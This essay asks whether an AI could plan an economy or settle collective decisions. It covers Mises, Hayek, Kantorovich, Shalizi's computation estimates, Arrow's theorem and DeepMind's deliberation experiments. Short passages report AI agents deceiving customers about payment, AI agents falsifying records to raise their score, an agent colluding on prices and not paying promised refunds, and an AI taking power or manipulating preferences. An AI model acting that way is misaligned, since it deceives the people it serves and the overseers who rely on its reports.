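An AI running a country, whether it had taken over or a government had put it in charge, would have to decide every day what to produce, where to send it and who should get it. The economy is the part of civilisation that people have tried hardest to solve by calculation. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether this was possible, and the Soviet Union ran its economy by plan for about sixty years.

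### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which considers a state that lets people buy consumer goods with money but owns all the factories, machines and raw materials. Nobody buys or sells those, so they have no market prices. Suppose the planners can build a bridge from steel or from concrete. A private builder would compare the costs, which reflect what other people would pay to use the same materials. The planners can count tonnes of steel and hours of labour, but they have no common unit for adding them up.

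Other economists had already shown that the right prices are the solution to a large system of equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that nobody had to. A planning board could announce a price, watch for shortages and surpluses, and correct it by a rule such as

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,[D(p_t) - S(p_t)],$$

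where $D$ and $S$ are the amounts people want to buy and sell at the price $p_t$, and $k$ sets the size of the correction. The price rises during a shortage, falls during a surplus and stops changing when the two amounts match.

Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. But he also accepted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, left consumer goods to the market and wanted actual sales to confirm the computer's forecasts.

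By then, Hayek had made a different objection, which a faster computer would not overcome. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he grants that if one mind had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But the information is scattered. One shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and one manager knows which machine is standing idle this week. Official statistics leave out such facts because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wants to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about everywhere else from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the mine.

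Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle. That leaves open the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could plan an economy.

### Soviet planning and Kantorovich's method

The Soviet planning committee, Gosplan, worked mainly with balance sheets. For each important material, planners listed next year's sources and uses, then changed the targets until the two sides matched. Each change unbalanced other sheets. If a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 20 kilograms of steel, then 1,000 extra tonnes of steel need 500 tonnes of coal, which need 10 more tonnes of steel, which need 5 more tonnes of coal. With two goods, the adjustments quickly become small, but with thousands, planners working by hand could follow only the first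 few rounds, so the final plan often allocated more of a material than would be produced. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post based on histories of the period, calls the manual system "kind of a trainwreck" and quotes a researcher who spent 90% of his time cleaning data.

Soviet managers who missed their targets risked demotion or a posting to the provinces, and in the early decades, death. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet planners, points out that a manager judged on quantity would rather make ten million defective items than slightly fewer good ones. The review blames allocation more than these incentives, because a good factory could stand idle for lack of a part that nobody had assigned to it.

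Soviet planning did industrialise the country and equip an army that defeated Germany, but it served consumers much less well. The foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay cites official figures showing that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state distribution. The foreword is openly partisan, and the figures describe an economy close to collapse rather than a typical Soviet year.

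A better method already existed. In 1939, the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was helping a plywood trust divide work among its machines when he found a general technique, now called linear programming. The planner chooses a list of quantities $x$ to

$$\text{maximise } c^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax \le b,\; x \ge 0,$$

where $c$ gives the value of each product, $b$ the available resources and $A$ the amount of each resource that each product uses up.

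Suppose a workshop has 40 machine-hours and 60 kilograms of wool. A coat takes one hour and 2 kilograms, a blanket takes one hour and 1 kilogram, and the planner values a coat at 5 and a blanket at 3. The best plan is 20 of each, worth 160. One more machine-hour would raise the value of the best plan by 1, and one more kilogram of wool would raise it by 2. These increases are called "shadow prices". The planner can use them to see how much each resource is worth, although nobody has ever traded it.

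Shadow prices answer Mises's objection in principle. But the planner still needs truthful figures for the hours and the wool, and someone has to decide that a coat is worth 5. Soviet planners used the method on limited problems but never came close to planning the whole economy with it.

### How long the calculation would take

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimates how long a computer would need to plan the whole Soviet economy in Kantorovich's way. Shalizi, a statistician, starts from the economist Alec Nove's figure of 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and size of brown shoe separately. The best general guarantee for the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

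$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^{2}\,\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities to choose, $m$ is the number of constraints and $\varepsilon$ is the error the planner will accept. If $m$ grows in step with $n$, the time grows like $n^{3.5}$, so doubling the number of goods makes the calculation about 11 times as long.

In 2012, a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second. But the plan has to count the same winter coat in Smolensk and in Moscow as two goods, because a coat in one city is no use to someone in the other. With a thousand locations, the number of quantities rises to 12 billion. The calculation then takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

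Shalizi argues against several ways around the problem. Calculating only the prices, and letting firms do the rest, takes about as long as calculating the plan. A rougher plan saves little time, because the computing time depends on $\varepsilon$ only through a logarithm. Planners could divide the calculation among many processors that run mostly independently, but each processor would then be much like a firm in a market.

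The table redoes the estimate for El Capitan, the American supercomputer ranked fastest in the world in November 2025. It performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. The rows marked "same formula" assume that Shalizi's "few minutes" means three minutes and that a 2012 desktop performed 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. The "direct count" rows assume that each good in each place is linked to 50 others, that each step of the calculation takes four operations per link, and that a million steps are enough. The figure of 12 trillion allows for a thousand dates as well as a thousand locations.

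| Method | Quantities to plan | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalizi's estimate | 12 billion | Fast desktop | 1,000 years |
| Same formula | 12 billion | El Capitan at full speed | 4 days |
| Same formula | 12 billion | El Capitan at 1% of full speed | 1 year |
| Same formula | 12 trillion | El Capitan at full speed | 300 million years |
| Direct count | 12 billion | El Capitan at 1% of full speed | 2 minutes |
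| Direct count | 12 trillion | El Capitan at 1% of full speed | 1.5 days |

Supercomputers often reach only about 1% of full speed on scattered data like this. The improvement over Shalizi's estimate also comes more from the choice of machine than from recent progress. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 would have needed about a year at full speed to do the job that takes El Capitan four days.

The choice of method matters even more. Shalizi's formula gives the number of steps guaranteed to be enough for the hardest possible problem of a given size. For 12 million goods, that is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> steps, which would have taken a 2012 desktop two million years. Commercial programs needed minutes because most goods have no direct connection with each other. A shoe factory uses leather and thread, but no jet fuel. The direct count assumes that the same would be true of a whole economy.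 Even then, it is optimistic, because nobody can guarantee that a million steps would be enough, and the largest version would strain El Capitan's memory.

Both methods also assume that doubling production means doubling every input, which is false when there are fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs nearly as much with ten passengers as with a hundred. No general method efficiently finds the best plan for an economy full of such costs, though airlines still draw up good schedules by settling for less than the best. Shalizi adds that fixed costs also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient, so a planner who fell short of the ideal might still match a real market.

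Better hardware and algorithms could therefore largely remove the computational obstacle. A planner would still have to collect knowledge that people hold locally, get honest reports from people with reasons to lie, and choose what the plan should maximise. More intelligence would help the planner collect knowledge and detect lies, but it would not settle whose wants the plan should serve.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

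Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more data. Their model has $N$ local managers and a headquarters that can handle $K$ of their businesses. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

$$g > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,a\right),$$

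where $g$ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and $a$ is the share of that value that the manager could achieve alone. The formula assumes that the managers are alike and that their knowledge can be transferred. For 100 shops with $a$ at 0.5, a headquarters that can handle only 20 of them needs $g$ to be above about 7.6. One that can handle all 100 needs only about 1.5.

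Retailing has already moved in this direction. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third.

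But these companies plan inside a market. Walmart can see what its suppliers and rivals charge, and it can tell from its profits whether a decision was good. A planner for the whole economy would have no market prices to copy.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that AI will favour the centre. A franchise's headquarters understands marketing and supply chains, while its local managers often follow a manual. If AI makes knowledge easy to copy, a café owner could get the headquarters' skills and leave the franchise, provided the owner can buy good AI from competing suppliers. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a 2023 commentary reprinted by Khaleej Times, worries that a few AI companies will themselves centralise information.

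Other critics think that much local knowledge can't be copied. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a borrower asks for more time. She couldn't list the cues she noticed, and whoever assembled an AI's training data would have to decide which ones to record. This is a good reason to expect gaps in the AI's knowledge, but a weak reason to expect them to be permanent. The article mentions that the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of such knowledge, and cars now drive themselves.

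The article's stronger point is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People discovered that they wanted one after it went on sale. An AI might guess better than Sony's researchers, but it would still have to sell the product to find out whether it was right. A planner could run thousands of such trials if it let customers refuse what it offered and let many products fail, but it would then be copying much of what markets do.

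Even some AI developers side with Hayek. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines said that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in DBx 2026). The company expects any attempt to gather everyone's knowledge into one central intelligence to have the same problem. DBx, an economics blogger, adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That goes too far, since Walmart's central managers already make decisions that thousands of shopkeepers once made.

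### Shops run by AI

A few small trials have tested how well AI agents handle the local details of running a business. In Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

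A second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models, better record-keeping and stricter purchasing procedures, and the business mostly stopped losing money. A version in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom lost more than $1,000 after reporters talked the agent into giving its stock away, partly by showing it forged company documents.

In 2026, Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where they ordered stock and hired human staff. The café's agent bought thousands of napkins and rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

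These agents had an easier job than a central planner, because they had market prices to work with and only had to make a profit. They still made mistakes that an ordinary shopkeeper would have avoided. The improvement between the two phases of Project Vend suggests that such mistakes will become rarer. Some of that improvement came from better procedures rather than more intelligent models.

### Managers with reasons to lie

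Soviet managers hid spare capacity, because a factory that beat its target usually got a higher one the next year. They also asked for more materials than they needed. Shalizi writes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies, since an optimal plan based on false figures may be a bad plan.

Planners can design bonuses that reward managers for reporting their capacity honestly, at least for a while. Suppose a manager earns 2 roubles for each unit promised and 1 rouble for each unit above the promise, and loses 3 roubles for each unit short. A manager who can make 100 units earns 200 roubles by promising 100, but 190 by promising 90 or 110. Soviet planners introduced bonuses of this kind in the 1970s. But if an honest promise this year means a harder target next year, the manager still gains by hiding capacity.

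An AI could check managers' reports against electricity use, satellite photographs and deliveries, and would catch many lies that Gosplan missed. But managers would then learn what it checks. Human Progress, a website that favours free markets, argues that planners' data become unreliable as people change their behaviour to avoid the system. It adds that in countries that abandoned socialism, meaningful prices returned only after private trade and budget discipline did, and that computing power did not bring them back.

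If AIs replaced the managers, they might lie about their factories too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own records to get a better score. In a simulated vending business in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 promised refunds that it never paid and agreed prices with its competitors. If a planner rewarded its local agents for meeting targets, it would have to check them much as Gosplan checked its managers. The planner would also still depend on what people told it about their needs, and a town that wanted a new hospital would have a reason to exaggerate.

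### What the plan should maximise

Kantorovich's method needs an objective function, a rule that scores outcomes so that a planner can tell which is better and by how much. In the workshop example, the rule was the decision to count a coat as 5 and a blanket as 3. Kantorovich avoided part of the difficulty of setting such values by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, for example three coats to every two blankets, and then maximising the total, but as Shalizi points out, somebody still has to choose the proportions.

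An AI could do the tedious part of this work. No human planner has real preferences among 12 billion combinations of goods and places, but an AI could estimate from people's behaviour what each person would choose. People want different things, though, and the plan can't give everyone everything they want. Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but whoever filled in the details would make further choices about who gets what. A dictator would also have to leave most of the details to officials.

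Markets respond to what people want only as far as those people can pay, an objective few would choose if they saw it written down. A rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's hunger, so Shalizi thinks markets work better when incomes are more equal. He also values the feedback markets provide, because people often dislike what they thought they wanted, and sellers quickly learn this from their sales.

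Planning works best when nearly everyone accepts a simple aim. During the Second World War, the United States government rationed steel, copper and aluminium among its arms programmes, and most citizens agreed that winning came first. An AI whose only aim was to have more computers and power stations would have an even simpler goal, and it would not need to find out how much people value consumer goods such as coats.

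## Agreeing on what society should aim at

A planner working for people has to get its objective from them, and some writers deny that a correct objective exists. If they are right, "solving civilisation" has no correct answer, unlike a chess puzzle, so a more intelligent system could not find one.

### Wicked problems

The classic statement of this view is *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973) by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at the University of California, Berkeley. They contrast "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. In a tame problem, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, the task is clear and anyone competent can tell whether someone has solved it. They think nearly all questions of public policy are wicked, from where to route a motorway to how to control crime.

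Four of the ten properties of wicked problems matter most here. First, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty might be a shortage of income, jobs, skills or good health, and each description implies a particular remedy, so planners can't define the problem before they consider solutions. Second, it has no stopping rule. There is no equivalent of checkmate in chess, so planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience. Third, solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people judge them by their own interests and values. Fourth, there is no ultimate test of a solution, because a policy's consequences continue for generations and the later ones may outweigh the earlier ones.

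A superintelligence could help by thinking of more remedies for poverty and predicting more of their effects, though chaos would limit its predictions. But predicting that a policy will make the country richer and less equal does not settle whether to adopt it.

Other scholars think the concept is overstated. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing "wickedness"*, argue that the sharp distinction between wicked and tame problems rests on a mistaken view of natural science, and that policy problems differ from other problems only in degree. John Alford and Brian Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, object to treating hard problems as a single intractable group. They sort them by how well people understand them and how much the people involved disagree.

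The evidence suggests that policy problems vary in how clearly they can be defined. Eradicating smallpox was a policy problem with a clear formulation, a stopping point and a test. People can even agree on an objective function for a single institution. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Americans changed the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old formula was based on patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain, which raised doubts about its fairness to the elderly and to urgent cases. After many rounds of public consultation, it was replaced by a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. Agreeing on the aim of this small part of one country's health system took 20 years.

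### Three voters and three options

Disagreement would be easier to manage if everyone could rank the options and an impartial machine could combine the rankings. The French mathematician Condorcet found a problem with this in 1785. Suppose a town has three voters and can afford only one of a hospital, a railway and a tax cut.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
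| Ana | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
| Ben | Railway | Tax cut | Hospital |
| Chloe | Tax cut | Hospital | Railway |

Ana and Chloe prefer the hospital to the railway. Ana and Ben prefer the railway to the tax cut. But Ben and Chloe prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Whatever the town chooses, two of its three voters would rather have something else. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

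The order of voting then decides the result. If the town first votes between the hospital and the railway, the hospital wins that vote but loses the next one to the tax cut. If it starts with the railway and the tax cut, the hospital wins overall. If it starts with the tax cut and the hospital, the railway wins overall. An AI that drew up the agenda could choose the winner without lying to anyone or changing anyone's mind.

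Such cycles are not very common. If voters in a large electorate ranked three options at random, about 9% of elections would have no option that beat both the others. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Adrian van Deemen, 2014) collected 265 real elections from earlier studies and found 25 with a cycle, also about 9%. The true share may be lower, since researchers are more likely to report a cycle than its absence.

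### Arrow's theorem

A better rule than majority voting might seem to be the remedy. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that turns the voters' rankings into one ranking for society. He proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings.
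2. Collective rationality: the answer is a complete and consistent ranking. If society ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, it ranks *x* at least as high as *z*.
3. The Pareto condition: if every voter prefers *x* to *y*, society ranks *x* above *y*.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each voter ranks those two against each other.
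5. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preference between any two options always becomes society's, whatever the others want.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, as the town's cycle shows. The fourth is the least obvious, and the Borda count breaks it. Under this rule, a voter with four options gives 3 points to the best, 2 to the next, then 1 and 0. Suppose two voters rank the options A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves A to the bottom, B wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

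The main step of the proof uses the same three rankings as the town's cycle. Suppose Ana and Ben always get their way when they agree. Both rank the railway above the tax cut, so society does too. If society also ranks the railway above the hospital, Ben has prevailed against both of the others. If it doesn't, it must rank the hospital above the tax cut to be consistent, and Ana has prevailed against both of the others. Either way, the other conditions extend that person's power from one pair of options to every pair. With more voters, the proof starts with the whole electorate, which must get its way when it is unanimous, and keeps dividing the powerful group until only one person is left.

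A superintelligence could search for rules faster than a person could, but it could not get around this. With three voters, three options and no ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings and about 10<sup>168</sup> rules that assign society a ranking for each one. Only three of those rules meet the Pareto and independence conditions. One always copies Ana's ranking, one Ben's and one Chloe's.

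### Voters who misreport their preferences

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters submit their true rankings. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voters can sometimes get a better result by lying. This holds for any rule that accepts every possible ranking, always picks one winner without using chance, and allows each of at least three options to win under some combination of votes, unless a single voter always decides the outcome.

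In the Borda example, if the third voter really thinks A is second best, they can get the result they want, a win for B, by ranking A last.

Greater intelligence could make strategic voting a bigger problem. Wesley Holliday and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained tens of thousands of neural networks to vote strategically in simulated committees. The networks could easily manipulate the Borda count, even with little information about the other votes. They were much less successful with instant-runoff voting, in which the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes is eliminated in each round. A voting rule that works today because few voters can work out how to gain by misreporting their preferences might stop working when every voter has an AI adviser.

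### Giving up a condition

A society can still make collective decisions under the theorems, but it has to give up at least one of their conditions, and some are less painful to lose than others.

One option is to give up the unrestricted domain. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that one option beats every other in a majority vote if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If five voters want tax rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, then 30% beats any other rate. The town's three projects can't lie on such a line, because each project is somebody's last choice, and no voter would rank the middle one last.

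Discussion may bring real preferences closer to this pattern. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (Christian List and colleagues, 2013) compared people's rankings before and after organised deliberation and found that they moved closer to it, mainly on issues that had not already received much public attention.

Another option is to use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that this avoids Arrow's result only if one can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose the town's voters score the projects out of 10.

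| | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Chloe | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The hospital has the highest total, but the tax cut is best for the person who does worst. If Ben feels everything twice as strongly as the others, so that his scores should count double, the railway has the highest total. A superintelligence might estimate the strength of Ben's feelings far better than any pollster could, but it could not measure whether the town ought to maximise the total or protect the person who does worst. Some philosophers believe that such questions have true answers, which a superintelligence might discover, but it would still have to convince people who had good reasons for the other view.

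### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to let people's votes choose the formula. They used a game in which four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three all receive the same amount as each other, which is at most 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so selfish players contribute nothing and the group loses the growth.

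The team trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained another system to design a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. New human players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one rival rule, then voted on which to play again. More than 3,000 people took part in these comparisons.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
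| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to each player's contribution | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players contribute | 54.5% |
| AI rule designed for purely rational players | Mostly to the poorer players, if coins are unequal | 57.2% |
| Human referees | As trained referees decide, for £2 a vote | 62.4% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When inequality was greatest, it won 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to show which rule voters preferred.

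Neither theorem applied to the experiment, because players only ever chose between two rules and both theorems require at least three options. Players also couldn't gain by voting insincerely, because the chance of playing under a rule again was equal to its share of the group's votes. Legislatures usually have more than two options, and few would decide by lottery.

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Saetra et al., 2022) describes Koster and colleagues' approach as essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. That is fair, but it is less of a criticism than it sounds, because the experiment did find a rule that most players preferred to the standard ones. A bigger problem is that the experiment was narrow, since everyone was playing for money and nobody had to weigh money against liberty or religion. Koster and colleagues themselves say that their results do not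 support government by AI.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a later DeepMind system that lets people state their opinions in their own words. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reasoned together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A simulated election based on these predictions selects the leading drafts. Participants vote on those drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions.

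The simulated election uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting that can produce a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. It also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. It violates independence, one of the five conditions that Arrow's theorem shows cannot all be met at once.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write a rival statement. These mediators received training and were offered a bonus for winning, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, though outside judges saw no clear difference in how fairly the machine's and the mediators' statements summarised people's opinions.

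The process also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Reading each other's opinions without a mediator had no such effect. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so having a good written compromise may matter more than whether an AI wrote it.

Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but 200 formed a representative sample of the population and met online for three weekly sessions. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, although a sample of this size could have missed a small effect.

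A group can endorse a statement without making a decision. Five people might all agree that prison should be a last resort and still disagree about whom to release. The participants also had no reason to misreport their opinions, because nothing depended on the result. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that the effect of strategic lying on the system is an open question.

They also worry that statements written for very large groups might be too bland to be useful. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables in stages. But staged voting has the well-known weakness that a minority can win. If nine people sit at three tables of three, four of them can win by forming a majority at two tables. A system that looks for common ground is less vulnerable to this than a simple vote, but whoever assigned the seats would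 still have some power over the result.

### Criticism and use since 2025

Later evidence on AI mediation is mixed. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in live three-person discussions about dividing money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without a facilitator, and the average for feeling heard was 4.5 without one and 4.4 with one. The AI guided a conversation, whereas the Habermas Machine drafts statements from private opinions, so this was not a replication. Still, the study gives no sign that adding an AI generally makes people feel better represented.

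Political theorists object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the philosopher Alessandro Volpe's point that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. His *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) adds that the machine gives people a secondary role. The objection about built-in choices is more serious because it raises the problem of Arrow's conditions again, since somebody has to decide which condition the system will break and most users will never know.

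Attention is another limit, since participants still have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This would save a great deal of time, but people would have to check that their representatives spoke for them faithfully. A representative seeking the best result for its client would also have reason to exaggerate, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem predicts.

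Governments have so far used AI mostly to hear from more people, leaving the decisions to humans. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers cases in 22 countries. In Finland, more than 18,000 people joined a consultation on Polis, a platform that groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements. In Cambridge, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses. In the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents said what mattered most to them in adult social care, and 41 then discussed it in depth online, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. Tools like these might have shortened the 20 years of kidney consultations by speeding up the collecting and sorting of opinions.

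Whether people will accept AI as a mediator is less certain. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that some groups may be much less willing to take part if the mediator is an AI.

### Coordination and disagreement

Some people who expect superintelligence soon think these difficulties are temporary. They argue that smarter participants can solve most coordination problems, and that within a few decades AI will change institutions so much that today's failures will be irrelevant.

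There is a good case that AI could help where everyone would gain from acting together but something prevents it. In the coin game, for example, players held back their coins under an equal split, and an AI found a rule that most of them liked better. War may be a much larger example. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is so destructive, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They often fail to reach it because each side hides its real strength or can't trust the other to keep a promise. An AI that both sides trusted could estimate their strength and monitor the agreement.

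Greater intelligence can remove the obstacle behind some impossibility theorems, which is that people can hide what they want. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what a house is worth to them, and either might value it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the house more, unless somebody else puts in money. An AI that could work out both values could propose a price between them. It might also prevent strategic voting by working out what voters want, though many people would object to a government that could do that.

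Arrow's theorem is different because it already assumes that the rule is based on everyone's true ranking, so better information wouldn't help Ana, Ben and Chloe. They could still make a deal in which, for example, the town builds the hospital and compensates Ben and Chloe. A clever broker would find more such deals than people do now. Deals are much harder to find when people disagree about right and wrong. Someone who thinks a country has a duty to admit refugees is unlikely to accept payment for turning them away.

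An AI could also produce agreement by changing what people want. The Habermas Machine does this to some extent, and its participants seem to have changed their minds for reasons they could read and criticise. A far more persuasive system could get everyone to accept its preferred answer, and the measured rise in agreement would look much the same. That would be manipulation by the definitions used for institutions, even if everyone were happy with the result.

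An AI that took power for its own ends would avoid the difficulty of combining people's rankings, because a rule that always copies one member's ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. The theorem would apply again if several AIs with different aims tried to share power by combining their rankings.

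## Descriptions of a solved civilisation

People who can't agree on a ranking of every option may still agree on a rough description of success. Four possible descriptions are Nick Bostrom's "solved world", William MacAskill's "viatopia", Karl Popper's step-by-step removal of definite evils, and a short list of thresholds such as no famine, no great-power war and no extreme poverty. They differ in who would judge success, whether anyone could recognise it, whether the work would ever end, and how much of it a superintelligence could do quickly.

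### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and put it to good use. The world has reached technological maturity, his term for having nearly all the technological capabilities that are physically possible. Machines do everything useful better than people can, and people can redesign their own bodies and minds. Bostrom calls this a "solved world" and asks what would give life meaning there.

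Bostrom assumes a lot to get that far. In an earlier description of the book, he also supposed that people would "govern it well". In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he lists three difficulties to overcome before the world is solved: people must get AI to do what they want, stop each other from using it for war or oppression, and treat digital minds ethically if some AIs turn out to matter morally. The book sets all three aside. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the book's starting point as "total peace, vast wealth, and full eternal control" of extremely competent AI. Someone who doubts that an AI could solve civilisation quickly could therefore agree with everything in the book.

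Bostrom calls governance "a continuous effort by many people" and doesn't think it has a clever answer, which suggests that a solved world would need governing for as long as it lasted. One reason is population growth. According to a Times of Israel blog post by Daniel Smith, Bostrom argues that countries would have to limit population together because land is finite. If the economy grew until the average income was a thousand times today's and then stopped growing, ten doublings of the population would bring the average back to about where it started. That would take 300 years if the population doubled every 30 years, but digital minds that each made one copy a day could double ten times in ten days.

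Some problems would remain even with good government. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht, economic growth can't satisfy both. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would hardly need to work in a hundred years' time. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then and have spent most of the gains from growth on consumption, much of it to keep up with each other.

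The main subject of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is purpose. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between "shallow redundancy", in which machines take people's jobs, and "deep redundancy", in which effort outside work loses its point too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, or to study if an AI could write knowledge into the brain. Bostrom answers partly that people can invent purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. People can also give each other tasks that a machine can't take over. For example, a friend who asks for a wedding speech wants the speaker to have thought about it, even if an AI would write a better one.

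Philosophers disagree about whether such a life would be good enough. According to Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which deep redundancy would prevent. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds that plausible but points out that Bostrom never shows how to weigh pleasure and beauty against a loss of meaning. People in a solved world might therefore still disagree about whether it was a success.

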